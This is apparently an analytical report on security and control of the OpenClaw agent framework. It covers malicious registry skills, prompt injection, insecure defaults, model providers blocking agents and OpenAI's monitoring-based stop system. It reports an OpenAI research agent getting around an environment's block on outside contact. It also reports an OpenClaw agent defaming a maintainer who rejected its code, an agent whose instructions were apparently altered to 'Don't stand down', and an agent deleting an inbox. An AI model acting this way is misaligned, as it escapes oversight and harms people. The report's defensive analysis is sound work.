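By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177 days behind, because the delay grows every day until a better open model appears. Kimi scored 337 and Ergo 323, compared with 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the leading closed model. The French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October. Raschka ranks Kimi first among open-weight models, so Large 4 is presumably at least three months behind too.

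The table shows no steady narrowing since 2024, and the size of the gap depends on the measure. A Mozilla report put Chinese open models about four months behind the American frontier (Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). On another Artificial Analysis index, Kimi scored 55 in October, three points below the leader (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). By early December it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026). Closed models had improved, but the tests in that index also change between versions. Companies may have had stronger private models all along, which would make the true gap larger.

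The capabilities of open models have changed more than the gap between open and closed models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that hardly anyone used R1 for commercially valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's models a commercial success. A three-month delay mattered little for agents when even the best closed models were poor at running them, but now a model three months behind is good enough to run an agent, and anyone can download it.

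Few people can run the best open-weight models at home. Kimi K3.1 Pro has three trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the weights would fill about 1.5 terabytes of memory, roughly a hundred times what an ordinary laptop has. Most hobbyists therefore have to pay a company that hosts Kimi or run a much smaller model on their own hardware.

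According to Franzen, Kimi is also strong at software-security work, which is a reason to repeat the 2024 assessment of that risk. Kapoor and colleagues had assumed that defenders would keep better tools than attackers. If the best closed models are two to six months ahead, defenders have about that long to find and fix flaws before attackers can use an equally good model that no company monitors. That may be enough for a firm that installs updates every week. It is much less helpful to people who rarely update, like the owners of exposed Ollama servers.

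## What can the maintainers and the extension registry still change?

Owners who do install updates rely on OpenClaw's maintainers to produce them. The maintainers also choose the default settings and write the warnings. They control the project's name, its main GitHub repository, and ClawHub, the registry of skills. They can act within hours, without waiting for a court or another company.

The maintainers have less influence over copies that have diverged from the project. A new default mainly protects people who install OpenClaw afterwards, because owners who have already changed a setting usually keep it. A fix reaches a fork only if the fork's owner copies it over. One fork on GitHub still has the instructions from when the project was called Clawdbot, including the command to install it under that name. A fork's owner can also reverse the maintainers' decisions, sometimes by editing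 a single line.

Warnings work only if people read them. OpenClaw's *Security* (2026), a manual page dated 25 January, warned owners that no set-up was perfectly secure. A maintainer known as Shadow wrote on Discord that OpenClaw was "far too dangerous" for anyone who couldn't use a command line. People who paid an engineer to install OpenClaw may never have seen either warning.

Control of the name helps even less. The MIT licence covers the code and doesn't mention the name, so the foundation might be able to stop someone from publishing an altered version as OpenClaw, but it could not stop them from publishing the same code under another name. OpenClaw changed its name twice in a week and kept growing.

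### Did OpenClaw listen on the open internet by default?

Two security companies disagreed about OpenClaw's most important default, which controls where a new installation accepts connections from. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), SecurityScorecard reported that it accepted them through all of the computer's network interfaces. Censys reported that it accepted them only from the same computer. The maintainers were largely to blame for the tens of thousands of exposed control panels if SecurityScorecard was right, but most of the blame lies with whoever set up those copies if Censys was.

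The January manual supports Censys's account, giving the default as "loopback", which means only programs on the same computer can connect. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* found the same default in the code of an early February version. The manual does not show what the default was in the first versions, from November and December, but few people were using them.

SecurityScorecard's claim does fit installations that run in a container, which many people set up using a program called Docker. By default, the control panel accepts connections only from "the same computer". Inside a container, that means only the container itself, so the owner's browser could not reach the panel. OpenClaw's Docker set-up script therefore makes the panel accept connections from outside the container. OpenClaw's current manual page, *Security*, states that container images "default to an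 exposed bind".

Even then, strangers can reach the panel only if the surrounding network lets them through. A home router normally blocks them, but a rented server often has a public address. OpenClaw's *Network exposure* warns that traffic to a container can bypass the server's usual firewall rules, so an owner may wrongly believe the panel is closed to outsiders.

SecurityScorecard found 45% of the exposed copies on Alibaba Cloud and 24.5% on DigitalOcean. Both companies rent out servers, so many of the exposures probably came from how owners or hosting companies set up those servers. The maintainers can publish safe instructions, but a hosting company that offers a ready-made installation chooses its own defaults.

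The local default did not protect owners from every attack either. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) explains how one of the January flaws worked. An attacker put the address of their own server into a link to the control panel. When the owner opened the link, the panel connected to that server and sent it the owner's login token. The attacker could then use the owner's browser to reach the local gateway, weaken its settings and run commands.

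### What the security work changed

In January, the gateway required a token or password only if the owner had set one. The set-up wizard created a token automatically, but if the owner skipped the wizard, any program on the same computer could connect and change the agent's settings. By October, the gateway refused all connections until the owner had set up a way to log in. It also rejected blank passwords and the sample passwords in the manual.

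The maintainers also disabled an option that let browsers connect without the owner approving the device. The setting now has no effect, even if it is still in an owner's configuration file. An update can therefore override an unsafe choice an owner made earlier, but only if the owner installs the update.

In April, OpenClaw's developers tightened the limits on agents changing their own settings. They had kept a list of settings the agent was not allowed to change, which left any dangerous setting missing from the list unprotected. According to the vulnerability database OSV, version 2026.4.23 replaced that list with a short list of changes the agent may make, mostly to its prompt and model. This is better than forbidding one more setting, because the agent cannot change a setting the developers overlooked.

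Version 2.0, released in August, made it harder to install OpenClaw unsafely. According to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, the installer stops before changing anything if the setup would be open to the network without a login.

The maintainers have also improved how OpenClaw handles passwords and API keys. OpenClaw's *Shared secret store and egress proxy*, from October, describes a form where the owner can enter a key without it appearing in the chat or in the text the model reads. A proxy gives the agent's commands a placeholder instead of the real key, and inserts the key only in requests to websites the owner has approved for it. A malicious skill that stole the placeholder could not use it elsewhere. But the proxy is off by default and, according to OpenClaw's manual, does not replace isolating the agent's programs and network access.

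### What version 2.0 left undone

Version 2.0 still leaves the sandbox off by default. A sandbox is an isolated environment, such as a container, in which the agent runs its commands. Without one, the agent's tools run directly on the owner's machine, according to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* says that they also run without requiring approval by default. The February analysis of SecurityScorecard's claims had listed a default approval requirement as a protection that the firm overlooked. Either the default changed later or the analysis was wrong on this point.

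Stored keys were also still unencrypted in September. OpenClaw kept them in a database file that only the owner's user account could open, and advised owners who wanted stronger protection to use a password manager such as 1Password. Encryption would help if someone stole the disk or a backup, but it would do less against a malicious skill. OpenClaw has to decrypt a key to use it, and a skill running with the agent's permissions may be able to get the key the same way. Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem* argues for changing how access is delegated to agents instead of encrypting keys, though Auth0 sells login technology and has an interest in that answer.

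Version 2.0 also introduced shared sessions, in which several people work with one agent. The owner decides whether each person can read, suggest changes or take part directly. Help Net Security notes that these controls are not a security boundary. By default, an agent outside a sandbox can read the sessions of every other agent on the same gateway. The United Nations University (UNU) had found a related problem in shared installations, where one user's conversations, files and API keys became visible to another.

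The maintainers defend these choices by saying that OpenClaw is a personal assistant. Under the trust model, each gateway belongs to one person or to a team whose members trust each other, and people who don't trust each other should run separate gateways. The January manual explains that all private messages go into one session by default so the assistant can continue a conversation on another device. The trust model calls running commands without approval "intentional UX", meaning the maintainers want the agent to work this way for its user. An agent that asked before every command would be much less useful for clearing an inbox overnight.

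The maintainers also assume that someone will eventually trick the model. They advise owners to decide first who can message the agent, then what it can access, so that a successful trick does limited damage. They close reports of prompt injection without action unless the attack also gets past a login, a policy or a sandbox. OpenClaw's security policy also excludes reports about copies exposed to the internet.

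This position makes sense for an expert who sets those limits. It works less well for someone who keeps the defaults, because a stranger's email can then lead the agent to run commands with the owner's full permissions. With the sandbox off, the attack doesn't have to escape it, so the maintainers may not count the attack as a vulnerability, even though the owner can lose the same files.

Some of the risk comes from the access that makes the agent useful. Shea-Blymyer, a researcher quoted in Fortune (2026), says that more access makes such systems "more fun and interesting" but also more dangerous. Version 2.0 made installation much easier but did not make the sandbox standard. So it probably attracted more of the people Shadow had warned away, who are the least likely to set up a sandbox themselves.

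### What the audits of ClawHub found

The Clawdbot-era instructions describe the registry as "minimal" and explain that an agent can search it and install skills by itself. According to VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*, anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish there.

Attackers began uploading malicious skills in late January, disguised as cryptocurrency bots and productivity tools. Koi Security discovered the campaign and named it ClawHavoc. Digital Applied's *OpenClaw ClawHub Security* (2026) reports separate audits by Koi and Snyk. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also cites an estimate by Bitdefender. The count of 1,184 comes from *ClawHavoc*, an analysis by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy.

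| Who checked | What they examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | 2,857 skills | 341 malicious skills (12%) |
| Snyk | 3,984 skills | 283 that exposed API keys, tokens or passwords (7%) |
| Bitdefender | Skills from the registry's first few weeks | About 17% malicious |
| Antiy | The ClawHavoc campaign up to 5 February | 1,184 malicious packages from 12 accounts |
| Cisco | One skill | It sent data out and manipulated the agent without the user's knowledge |

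Snyk's figure measures carelessness, so it should not be added to the others. The skills Snyk flagged put keys into the text that the model reads, and those keys can then end up with the model company or in saved transcripts. Whoever wrote such a skill may have meant no harm. Cisco's test shows that a skill can attack its user, but not how common skills that do this are.

The counts of malicious skills also differ because researchers looked at different times and may have counted packages differently. The researchers agree that the problem was large, with between a tenth and a fifth of the skills malicious. Auth0 later reported more than 800 malicious skills, or about 20% of the registry.

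A single account published 677 of the 1,184 packages. Limiting how many skills a new account could upload would have stopped much of the campaign without anyone having to read the skills, at least until the attackers opened more accounts.

Registry checks matter a great deal because OpenClaw places few limits on what an installed extension can do. According to Unit 42, a skill has the same permissions as the agent, so a malicious skill can use any account the agent is logged in to. Plug-ins, which add code to the gateway, get the same trust as any other program on the machine. OpenClaw's policy treats harmful behaviour by an installed plug-in as something the owner accepted, unless the plug-in gets around a security check. After ClawHub removes a malicious skill, anyone who installed it still has to delete their own copy and replace any stolen keys.

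### Can scanning clean up the registry?

In early February, the project arranged for VirusTotal to check skills. VirusTotal is a Google service that runs files through many antivirus scanners and compares them with known malware. These checks could help against part of the ClawHavoc campaign, because some of its skills installed Atomic, a known program that steals passwords from Macs.

Scanners have more trouble with skills that contain harmful instructions in ordinary language. An instruction to copy a folder to an outside server could be a backup or a theft, depending on who owns the server. The skill does not need to contain malicious code, because the agent can write and run the command itself.

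It is uncertain how much scanning has reduced the share of malicious skills. The counts in the table all date from before scanning began or from its first days, so they provide a baseline but don't measure its effect. By June, the registry was about sixteen times as large as the collection Snyk had examined.

Human reviewers could not realistically check everything instead. During the spring, authors added about 350 skills a day. If each check took ten minutes, that would be 58 hours of work a day, which would require seven or eight full-time reviewers working every day. They would also have to check updates, since an author can publish a harmless skill and make it harmful later.

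### Containers as the default

*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* argues that agents like OpenClaw are insecure by default because they combine untrusted text, independent action, extensions and broad access to the machine. Other projects have chosen stricter defaults than OpenClaw. The paper's survey lists NanoClaw, which uses containers, and IronClaw, which encrypts the data it stores.

With NanoClaw, a malicious skill or a misunderstood request can normally damage only the folders the owner has shared with the container, which makes it safer than running commands directly on the machine. But an agent that manages a mailbox still needs access to it, so a container would not have stopped Yue's agent from deleting those messages. Containers can have flaws too, as 39 of OpenClaw's 470 advisories show.

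An owner can also isolate OpenClaw without switching to another framework. Docker, the container software company, offers sandboxes that give each agent its own small virtual machine, and lists both OpenClaw and NanoClaw as supported agents. This helps owners who know they need isolation, while NanoClaw's default also protects those who have never thought about it.

OpenClaw's maintainers could also turn the sandbox on by default, which would make most people who never change a setting safer. Some users would turn it off, and if the maintainers removed that option, someone would probably publish a fork without the restriction. These workarounds are not a strong reason to leave the sandbox off by default.

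### Can volunteers carry this responsibility?

The maintainers have plenty of people willing to write code but less capacity to check it. Version 2.0 combined more than 16,000 proposed changes, about half of all those the project had ever accepted. OpenClaw conceded in its announcement that the work had outgrown its release process. The project went nearly seven weeks without a release, while accepting an average of more than 300 changes a day, and a mistake in any of them could have introduced a new flaw.

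The project had invited some of this work by welcoming AI-written contributions in its Clawdbot-era instructions. Contributors can produce these far faster than maintainers can review them, so more contributors don't solve the problem unless some of them take on reviewing. Reviewing is slower and earns less recognition than adding a feature.

A foundation can pay staff to answer security reports and check skills even when no volunteer wants to, and it can keep the project going if Steinberger leaves. But its sponsors may prefer new features over slow security work, and one of them, OpenAI, also employs the person who makes the technical decisions. The University of Michigan's larger donation makes the foundation less dependent on OpenAI, and the licence lets others develop the code separately if they dislike the project's direction.

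Automatic security updates, turned on by default, would get fixes onto many neglected machines, which more staff alone would not do. But anyone who took over the update system could then run code on every machine that accepted its updates. The attack on Cline's users through a tampered update shows why the foundation would need to protect that system very carefully before turning it on for everyone.

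## Can model companies and hosts cut agents off?

A model company can act without waiting for owners to install anything. Most OpenClaw agents send every step of their work to a hosted model, and an agent with no backup model stops as soon as the company refuses its requests. Google and Anthropic both restricted OpenClaw's users in 2026. They did it to save computing capacity, not to prevent harm, but the results are the best evidence so far of how much a model company can achieve.

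### Subscription logins and API keys

An owner can pay for a hosted model by the token or by the month. To pay by the token, the owner gives OpenClaw an API key, which is a password for software, and the model company charges for everything the agent sends and receives with it. To pay by the month, the owner signs in with the account they use for the company's own apps. OpenClaw then sends its requests under that login, at no extra cost until the owner reaches the plan's limits.

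Companies priced these subscriptions for people who read each answer before typing the next question. According to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors*, a person might send dozens or perhaps hundreds of prompts a day, while a coding agent can generate thousands of requests.

An agent could use 100 million tokens a month by making about 67 model calls a day of 50,000 tokens each. Calls can get this large because the runtime resends the accumulated text at every step. Claw Times cites an analysis that found 93.4% of the tokens in programming work were input. At that share, the agent would send 93.4 million tokens and receive 6.6 million. OpenRouter's *Top AI Models Used by OpenClaw* (2026) lists May prices for Claude Opus 4.6 of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, so the monthly bill would be $632.

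| Model | Price per million tokens sent | Price per million received | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $632 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $379 |
| GLM 5 Turbo | $1.20 | $4.00 | $138 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | $0.30 | $1.20 | $36 |

Real bills would be lower where a company discounts repeated text. An owner on the $200 Max plan still had a good reason to prefer the subscription, and an owner who lost it could save far more by switching to a Chinese model than by using Claude less.

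The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) gives much larger sums, estimating that one busy agent could use $1,000 to $5,000 worth of computing in a day. It also reports that some users expected their costs to rise 10 to 50 times. But it lists Opus 4.6 at three times OpenRouter's price, so its daily estimate may be about three times too high.

### Google's restrictions and reversal

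In February, Google shut some subscribers out of Antigravity, its programming tool, because they had used their Antigravity login to run OpenClaw on Google's Gemini models. VentureBeat reported that some of them were paying $250 a month. Varun Mohan, an engineer at Google DeepMind, complained that a massive increase in "malicious usage" had degraded the service for everyone else. He seems to have used "malicious" to mean heavy use that the terms didn't allow, since he also accepted that some of these users hadn't known about the rule.

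Some users claimed to have lost their whole Google account, including their email. Google replied that it had blocked only their access to Antigravity. In *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, a discussion on Google's developer forum, one subscriber reported that OpenClaw had silently fallen back to the Antigravity login without being asked. Another argued that connecting OpenClaw to a Google login was much like reading Gmail in another company's mail program.

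Google had locked out people who broke its rule by accident, one of them for two weeks. It then announced on the forum that it was automatically restoring all the affected accounts. But Google kept the rule, and its terms give the use of OpenClaw with an Antigravity login as an example of a violation. Steinberger announced that OpenClaw would remove its support for Google.

### Anthropic's changes of mind

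VentureBeat reports that Anthropic had earlier introduced "client fingerprinting", which detects whether a request comes from Claude Code, its own coding agent, or from another program using the same login. On 20 February, Anthropic published terms that reserved subscription logins for its own products. The current version, *Legal and compliance*, tells developers to use API keys and forbids them to route requests through their users' subscriptions, and Anthropic can enforce these rules without warning.

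Anthropic gave some warning before its subscriptions stopped covering OpenClaw on 4 April. Owners could still use Claude with an API key or pay for "extra usage" on top of their plan. Anthropic offered each subscriber a one-time credit worth a month's subscription, discounts of up to 30% on extra usage bought in advance, and refunds for those who wanted to leave.

Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools", according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed*. Anthropic wanted to keep its limited capacity for customers of its own products and its API. Prompt caching was another reason. It stores the results of processing a piece of text and reuses them when the same text comes again, and VentureBeat reports that Anthropic had designed its own tools to make good use of it. A program that rearranges its text between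 requests benefits less from the cache, so the same job costs Anthropic more.

Steinberger and the investor Dave Morin tried to talk Anthropic out of the change but won only a week's delay. Steinberger accused the company of copying OpenClaw's popular features into its own closed product and then locking out the open-source one. Anthropic's own agent, Claude Code, remained part of the subscriptions, so the change gave it a price advantage.

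The accusation came from someone who by then worked for OpenAI, a direct competitor. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026) adds that Cherny contributed improvements that helped OpenClaw use the cache better, which would lower the bills of owners who moved to the API. His contributions fit a concern about cost better than a wish to get rid of OpenClaw, although Anthropic could have had both motives.

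In May, Anthropic announced that subscriptions would cover outside agents again, but only through a separate monthly credit. Zed, whose code editor the change affected, said the credit would be $20, $100 or $200 depending on the plan, with usage charged at API prices. Unused credit would expire. Many subscribers were hostile, and some said they were leaving for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI was offering new business customers two months of Codex free.

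The credit never took effect because Anthropic paused the plan on 15 June, the day it was due to start. Anthropic's help page *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) states that use through third-party apps still counts towards the ordinary subscription limits. In October, the company also added a monthly API credit to some plans. The help page doesn't mention OpenClaw, and the legal terms still forbid developers to offer a Claude login in their own apps. An owner who reads both could reasonably be unsure which set-ups are allowed.

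Competition seems to have limited what either company could do. Both could enforce a block within days, but each then faced angry paying customers, and a rival was ready to take Anthropic's customers. A company acting against a dangerous use would probably meet less resistance, since fewer customers would defend that use.

### What users did next

OpenRouter's monthly rankings give some idea of where OpenClaw's users went. They cover the 20 models that processed the most tokens for OpenClaw over the previous 30 days. The May ranking falls almost entirely after Anthropic's change. Adding up the models by developer gives these shares of the top 20:

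| Developer | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies | 48% | 93% |
| Anthropic | 23% | 2% |
| Other American companies | 26% | 5% |
| Not identified | 3% | None |

Token counts understate Anthropic's position because its models cost more. Codesota's *One year of weekly token data* (2026) put Anthropic at 12.3% of tokens but 46.3% of spending among the leading companies on OpenRouter in April. For OpenClaw alone, a rough estimate using listed prices and the same input-output split as before gives Claude about 77% of spending on the top 20 models in May. Like Claude's share of tokens, its estimated share of spending had fallen by November, to between 6% and 11%, depending on how many customers got the discounted price for requests that can wait.

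The May figures show that many people paid the metered price for Claude, at least for a while. It is unclear whether they were former subscribers, because OpenRouter's customers include people who had always paid by the token.

The later move to Chinese models had several causes and had begun before April. Fortune reported that Chinese models first passed American ones among the nine most used models on OpenRouter in early February. By the last full week of March, they were processing more than three times as many tokens as the American models (Li, 2026, *China LLM usage tops US for fourth week*). Those totals cover every kind of software, not just OpenClaw. Prices also kept falling. In November, OpenRouter listed DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at $0.006 per million tokens sent and $0.50 per million received. At those prices, the monthly bill in the example would fall to about $4.

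Anthropic's reversal may also have made the decline look larger than it was, because an owner who went back to a subscription login after June would disappear from OpenRouter's figures while still using Claude. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many owners switched back.

Some of the new favourites are open-weight models, including MiniMax M3.1 Flash, but OpenRouter's customers still run them on a company's servers. A host may therefore still be able to cut off agent owners who switched to open weights. Axios reported in April that some users were exploring running models on their own hardware to avoid usage limits. OpenRouter's rankings don't include models run that way.

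It is just as hard to tell how many people stopped. Claw Times reported that OpenClaw was using 822 billion tokens a day on OpenRouter at the beginning of April, and by 10 May the figure had fallen to 186 billion. Owners who had relied on a Claude subscription were never counted in the April figure, so their departure can't explain the drop. The top 20 models averaged nearly 400 billion tokens a day in the November ranking, more than twice OpenClaw's total on 10 May. OpenClaw's users as a group had found other models, whatever happened to individual owners.

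### What a model company can see

Neither company tried to separate harmful agents from harmless ones. Fingerprinting identifies the program that sent a request, not the owner's purpose. Someone who used OpenClaw to sort newsletters could no longer run it at the subscription price, while a fraudster with an API key could keep using it.

The model company can block agents more selectively because it receives a good deal of information from them. To book a restaurant, for example, OpenClaw might send the model the owner's free evenings and diet (FitzGerald, 2026, *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated*). The company also sees each tool call and its result, so it can often work out what an agent is doing at each step.

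The model company can't see whether the people affected have agreed. A model that writes a dating profile gets a name, some photos and an instruction. That request would not have shown that June Chong had never heard of MoltMatch. An intruder who has taken over an agent can also send requests that look just like the owner's. And the company can't see what a program written by the model does on the owner's computer unless the agent reports back.

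OpenAI looks for some kinds of misuse after it happens. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes how AI agents and human reviewers search for customers involved in cyberattacks, biological weapons or the copying of OpenAI's models, and for cases where a model itself has misbehaved. They can compare several accounts, which may reveal a pattern that no single request would. This approach is well suited to catching a criminal who sends thousands of suspicious requests, but much less useful to someone whose agent deletes an inbox in a few minutes after an ordinary instruction.

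An owner can also spread the work over several companies. FitzGerald recommends this for privacy, since no company then has a complete record of the owner's life. Someone planning a fraud can do the same, so that each company sees only a harmless part of the plan. Model companies could share what they know about suspicious customers, but that would reduce the privacy that attracts other owners to self-hosted agents.

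The developer of an open-weight model may not see any of the requests sent to it. If an American host runs a DeepSeek model, the requests go to that host, and only the host can refuse them.

### Cloud hosts

A company that rents out servers knows who pays for each server, which ports are open, how much traffic passes and where it goes. It normally can't read the traffic, because the connections to model companies and mail services are encrypted. It could in principle inspect the disk, but customers would hardly accept routine inspection. So a host can often tell that a server runs OpenClaw, and it can act on a complaint about spam or an attack, but it knows less about the agent's purpose than the model company does.

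A host has more power to stop an agent than a model company does, because the agent can't keep running by switching models if the host shuts down its server. Shutting down the server also stops everything else on it, which may include a shop's website or someone's backups. But an owner who has kept a copy of the agent's files can start it again with another host or on a spare computer at home.

Hosts that sell ready-made installations can do more good by making them safer than by shutting them down. They choose the version, the network settings and often the model, so they can set safer defaults for every new customer. Where they manage the software themselves, they can also update every copy at once. Alibaba Cloud and DigitalOcean hosted most of the exposed copies in SecurityScorecard's scan. If they closed the control panel to the internet by default, most of that exposure would gradually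 disappear, and most owners could still reach their agents through a chat app.

A managed service partly restores an operator's ability to fix everyone's copy, which open-source release takes away. But users who find the service's limits annoying can easily leave, and the licence lets other hosts offer the same software without those limits.

A model company can also set conditions for hosts. Anthropic allows them to offer Claude Code on their servers only if they leave the program unmodified and let each user sign in with their own credentials. Hosts may not resell Claude's services, so Anthropic can trace each request to a customer it has an agreement with. All of these controls depend on someone being able to identify the customer, which would be harder with agents that pay for their own hosting.

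### Agents at home

An agent that runs on its owner's computer with an open-weight model doesn't need a model company or a host, so neither can watch it or refuse its requests. The owner's internet provider can see that the computer connects to Gmail, but cannot tell whether a person or an agent is reading the mail.

Home hardware limits such an agent more than any rule does. The best open-weight models are far too large for home computers, but smaller ones already do some of OpenClaw's work. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, 18th in the November ranking, has 30 billion parameters. Compressed to half a byte each, they would take up about 15 gigabytes, which a well-equipped home computer can hold in memory. Owners who choose a model like this give up quality and speed, and probably become easier targets for prompt injection, but nobody can withdraw the model from them.

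The agent still needs accounts, so anyone who wants to stop it from outside has to act through the services it uses.

### Agents that a company runs itself

OpenAI has much more control over the agents in its own research. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes several layers of protection, including isolated environments and constant monitoring. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system of the same name that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to do so.

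凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) describes how OpenAI stops a job. A monitoring model checks the working model's reasoning and actions. If it finds a serious problem, it sends the job's ID to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped. The next time the job requests model output, OpenAI's servers check its permission and reject the request. This can be delayed by up to 35 seconds because the servers briefly store earlier permissions. If Control Room fails, the servers reject all requests that depend on it.

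The 35 seconds do not include the time people need to notice a problem and decide what to do. On 20 September, before OpenAI announced the system, a research agent found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to block this. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected it within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. A faster switch would have saved little of that time unless someone had also decided to use it sooner.

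Control Room covers OpenAI's research jobs, not its customers' agents. According to 凤凰网, the company can already take its public models offline by other means, and it can refuse a single customer's requests. If it refused an OpenClaw agent's requests, the runtime could switch to any other company's model the owner had set up, and a command already deleting files would keep running. OpenAI can stop its own agents more completely because it also controls the machines they run on and the tools they can use.

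## Can websites and online communities keep agents out?

An agent and its model can both run on a home computer, but the agent still has to use other people's websites, and the operators of those sites can turn it away. Volunteers who maintain the charting library matplotlib turned an agent away in February 2026.

On 9 February, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small change to make the library faster. Willison (2026) notes that the account was responding to a task labelled "good first issue", which marks easy work for newcomers, and that its profile had a suspicious string of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, closed the proposal two days later. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* explains that the task was open only to human contributors. The agent replied with a link to a blog post titled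 "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", which accused Shambaugh of insecurity and of "protecting his little fieldom".

The matplotlib maintainers kept the agent's code out, but they could not control what the agent published on its own website. GitHub hosted both the agent's account and that website, so it was better placed to act than the maintainers were.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software by itself. The agent was an OpenClaw instance running on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator denied ordering the post or reading it before publication, and apologised to Shambaugh. Shambaugh's own account, copied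 on Longterm Wiki, adds that the operator switched between several companies' models so that none of them had the full picture, and never explained why the agent kept running for six days after the post.

In a passage quoted on Hacker News, a discussion forum, the operator singled out two lines in the agent's instructions, "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". The operator did not know which model had added or changed some of the lines, but suspected that the agent's connection to Moltbook was involved. The operator is anonymous and has a reason to play down their own part. If their account is true, running the agent on an isolated machine protected the operator's data from it but did not protect Shambaugh.

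### What the projects' rules say

Shambaugh could point to a written policy, which few projects have. In *To Ban or not to Ban*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) started from the 800 most-starred repositories on GitHub, discarded those without software, and found explicit rules on AI contributions in only 37 projects. They found another 30 by following links from those rules. About half of the repositories in the final sample had adopted their rules in November 2025 or later.

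The researchers sorted the 67 projects by their main approach. Prohibitionist projects reject AI-generated contributions, in some cases because nobody can be sure where the code came from or what licence covers it. Projects that focus on boundaries and accountability accept AI-assisted work if contributors meet conditions such as disclosing the use of AI and taking responsibility for the result. Quality-first projects hold AI-assisted code to their existing standards instead of creating special ones. The sample can't show what share of open-source projects ban AI, because Yang and colleagues looked for projects with rules.

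Manita and Amari (2026), in *Regulating the Machine Contributor*, examined fewer policies but asked specifically about agents that act without a person approving each step. They scored six organisations from 0 to 5 on each of six subjects: disclosure, responsibility, human oversight, licensing, enforcement and maintainers' workload.

| Organisation | Position on autonomous agents | What enforcement rests on | Total score out of 30 |
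|---|---|---|---|
| LLVM (tools for building programs) | Ban | Maintainers' decisions | 20 |
| matplotlib | Ban | A ban on the account and a report to GitHub | 18 |
| OpenInfra (cloud software) | No ban, but a person must review the work | Community norms | 18 |
| SymPy (mathematics software) | Not addressed | Community norms | 12 |
| Apache Software Foundation | Not addressed | Community norms | 10 |
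| Linux Foundation | Not addressed | Left to others | 7 |

The totals measure how much a policy covers, not how well it keeps agents out. OpenInfra ties with matplotlib because it has detailed rules on licensing and on labelling AI-generated code, but these rules don't stop agents.

The agent sent SymPy a proposal on 11 February, and contributors recognised the account the next day. Someone pointed out on the project's mailing list that SymPy's policy had a gap, because it assumed a human was responsible for each contribution. Manita proposed an amendment, but SymPy closed it without adopting it, and the underlying issue was still open in May.

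Even matplotlib, which got full marks for enforcement, relied on a maintainer noticing that the contributor was an agent. Its penalties apply to an account, and the person behind it may remain unknown. LLVM sets a requirement that is harder to fake, which is that contributors must read all AI-generated code before asking for a review and be able to answer questions about it. This helps when a careless person submits code they don't understand, but the maintainer has to spend time asking the questions.

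Many of these projects lack time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, closed their paid bug-reporting scheme in February because low-quality AI-generated reports had overwhelmed them. Some projects in Yang and colleagues' sample stopped accepting code from outsiders altogether, which also shuts out people who would have become maintainers.

*Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that contributors do more of the checking. A project would publish a file, readable by people and agents, that sets out which changes are risky and what evidence must come with them. In a test with 15 reviewers, they identified the correct risk level in 37 of 38 cases with this material and in 15 of 37 without it. None of the 50 repositories the researchers audited had a comparable project-wide system. The file would make honest contributions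 easier to review, but an agent's owner would still have to choose to follow it.

### What each barrier can prove

Websites outside open source also struggle to tell who or what is visiting. The easiest measure is to prohibit agents in the terms of service. Customers agree to the terms when they open an account, so the website can close the account or sue if they break them. But the website can't tell from the agreement whether the customer or an agent is using the account.

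Websites can enforce their terms of service against companies. In 2022, a federal appeals court held that hiQ Labs had not broken the main American anti-hacking law by collecting public data from LinkedIn. LinkedIn then won its claim that hiQ had breached its user agreement. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, reports that the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction. Suing a hobbyist over one agent would rarely be worth the cost, so closing the account is the more realistic penalty.

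A login proves that a visitor has a valid password or access token. This keeps out strangers, but OpenClaw users give their agents these credentials on purpose. Rate limits, which cap how many requests an account can make in a given time, work even if the website doesn't know who is visiting. They can stop an agent from submitting hundreds of reports overnight, but they can't prevent a single harmful act. crabby-rathbun's proposals to matplotlib and SymPy came two days apart, which is probably too slow to trigger a rate limit.

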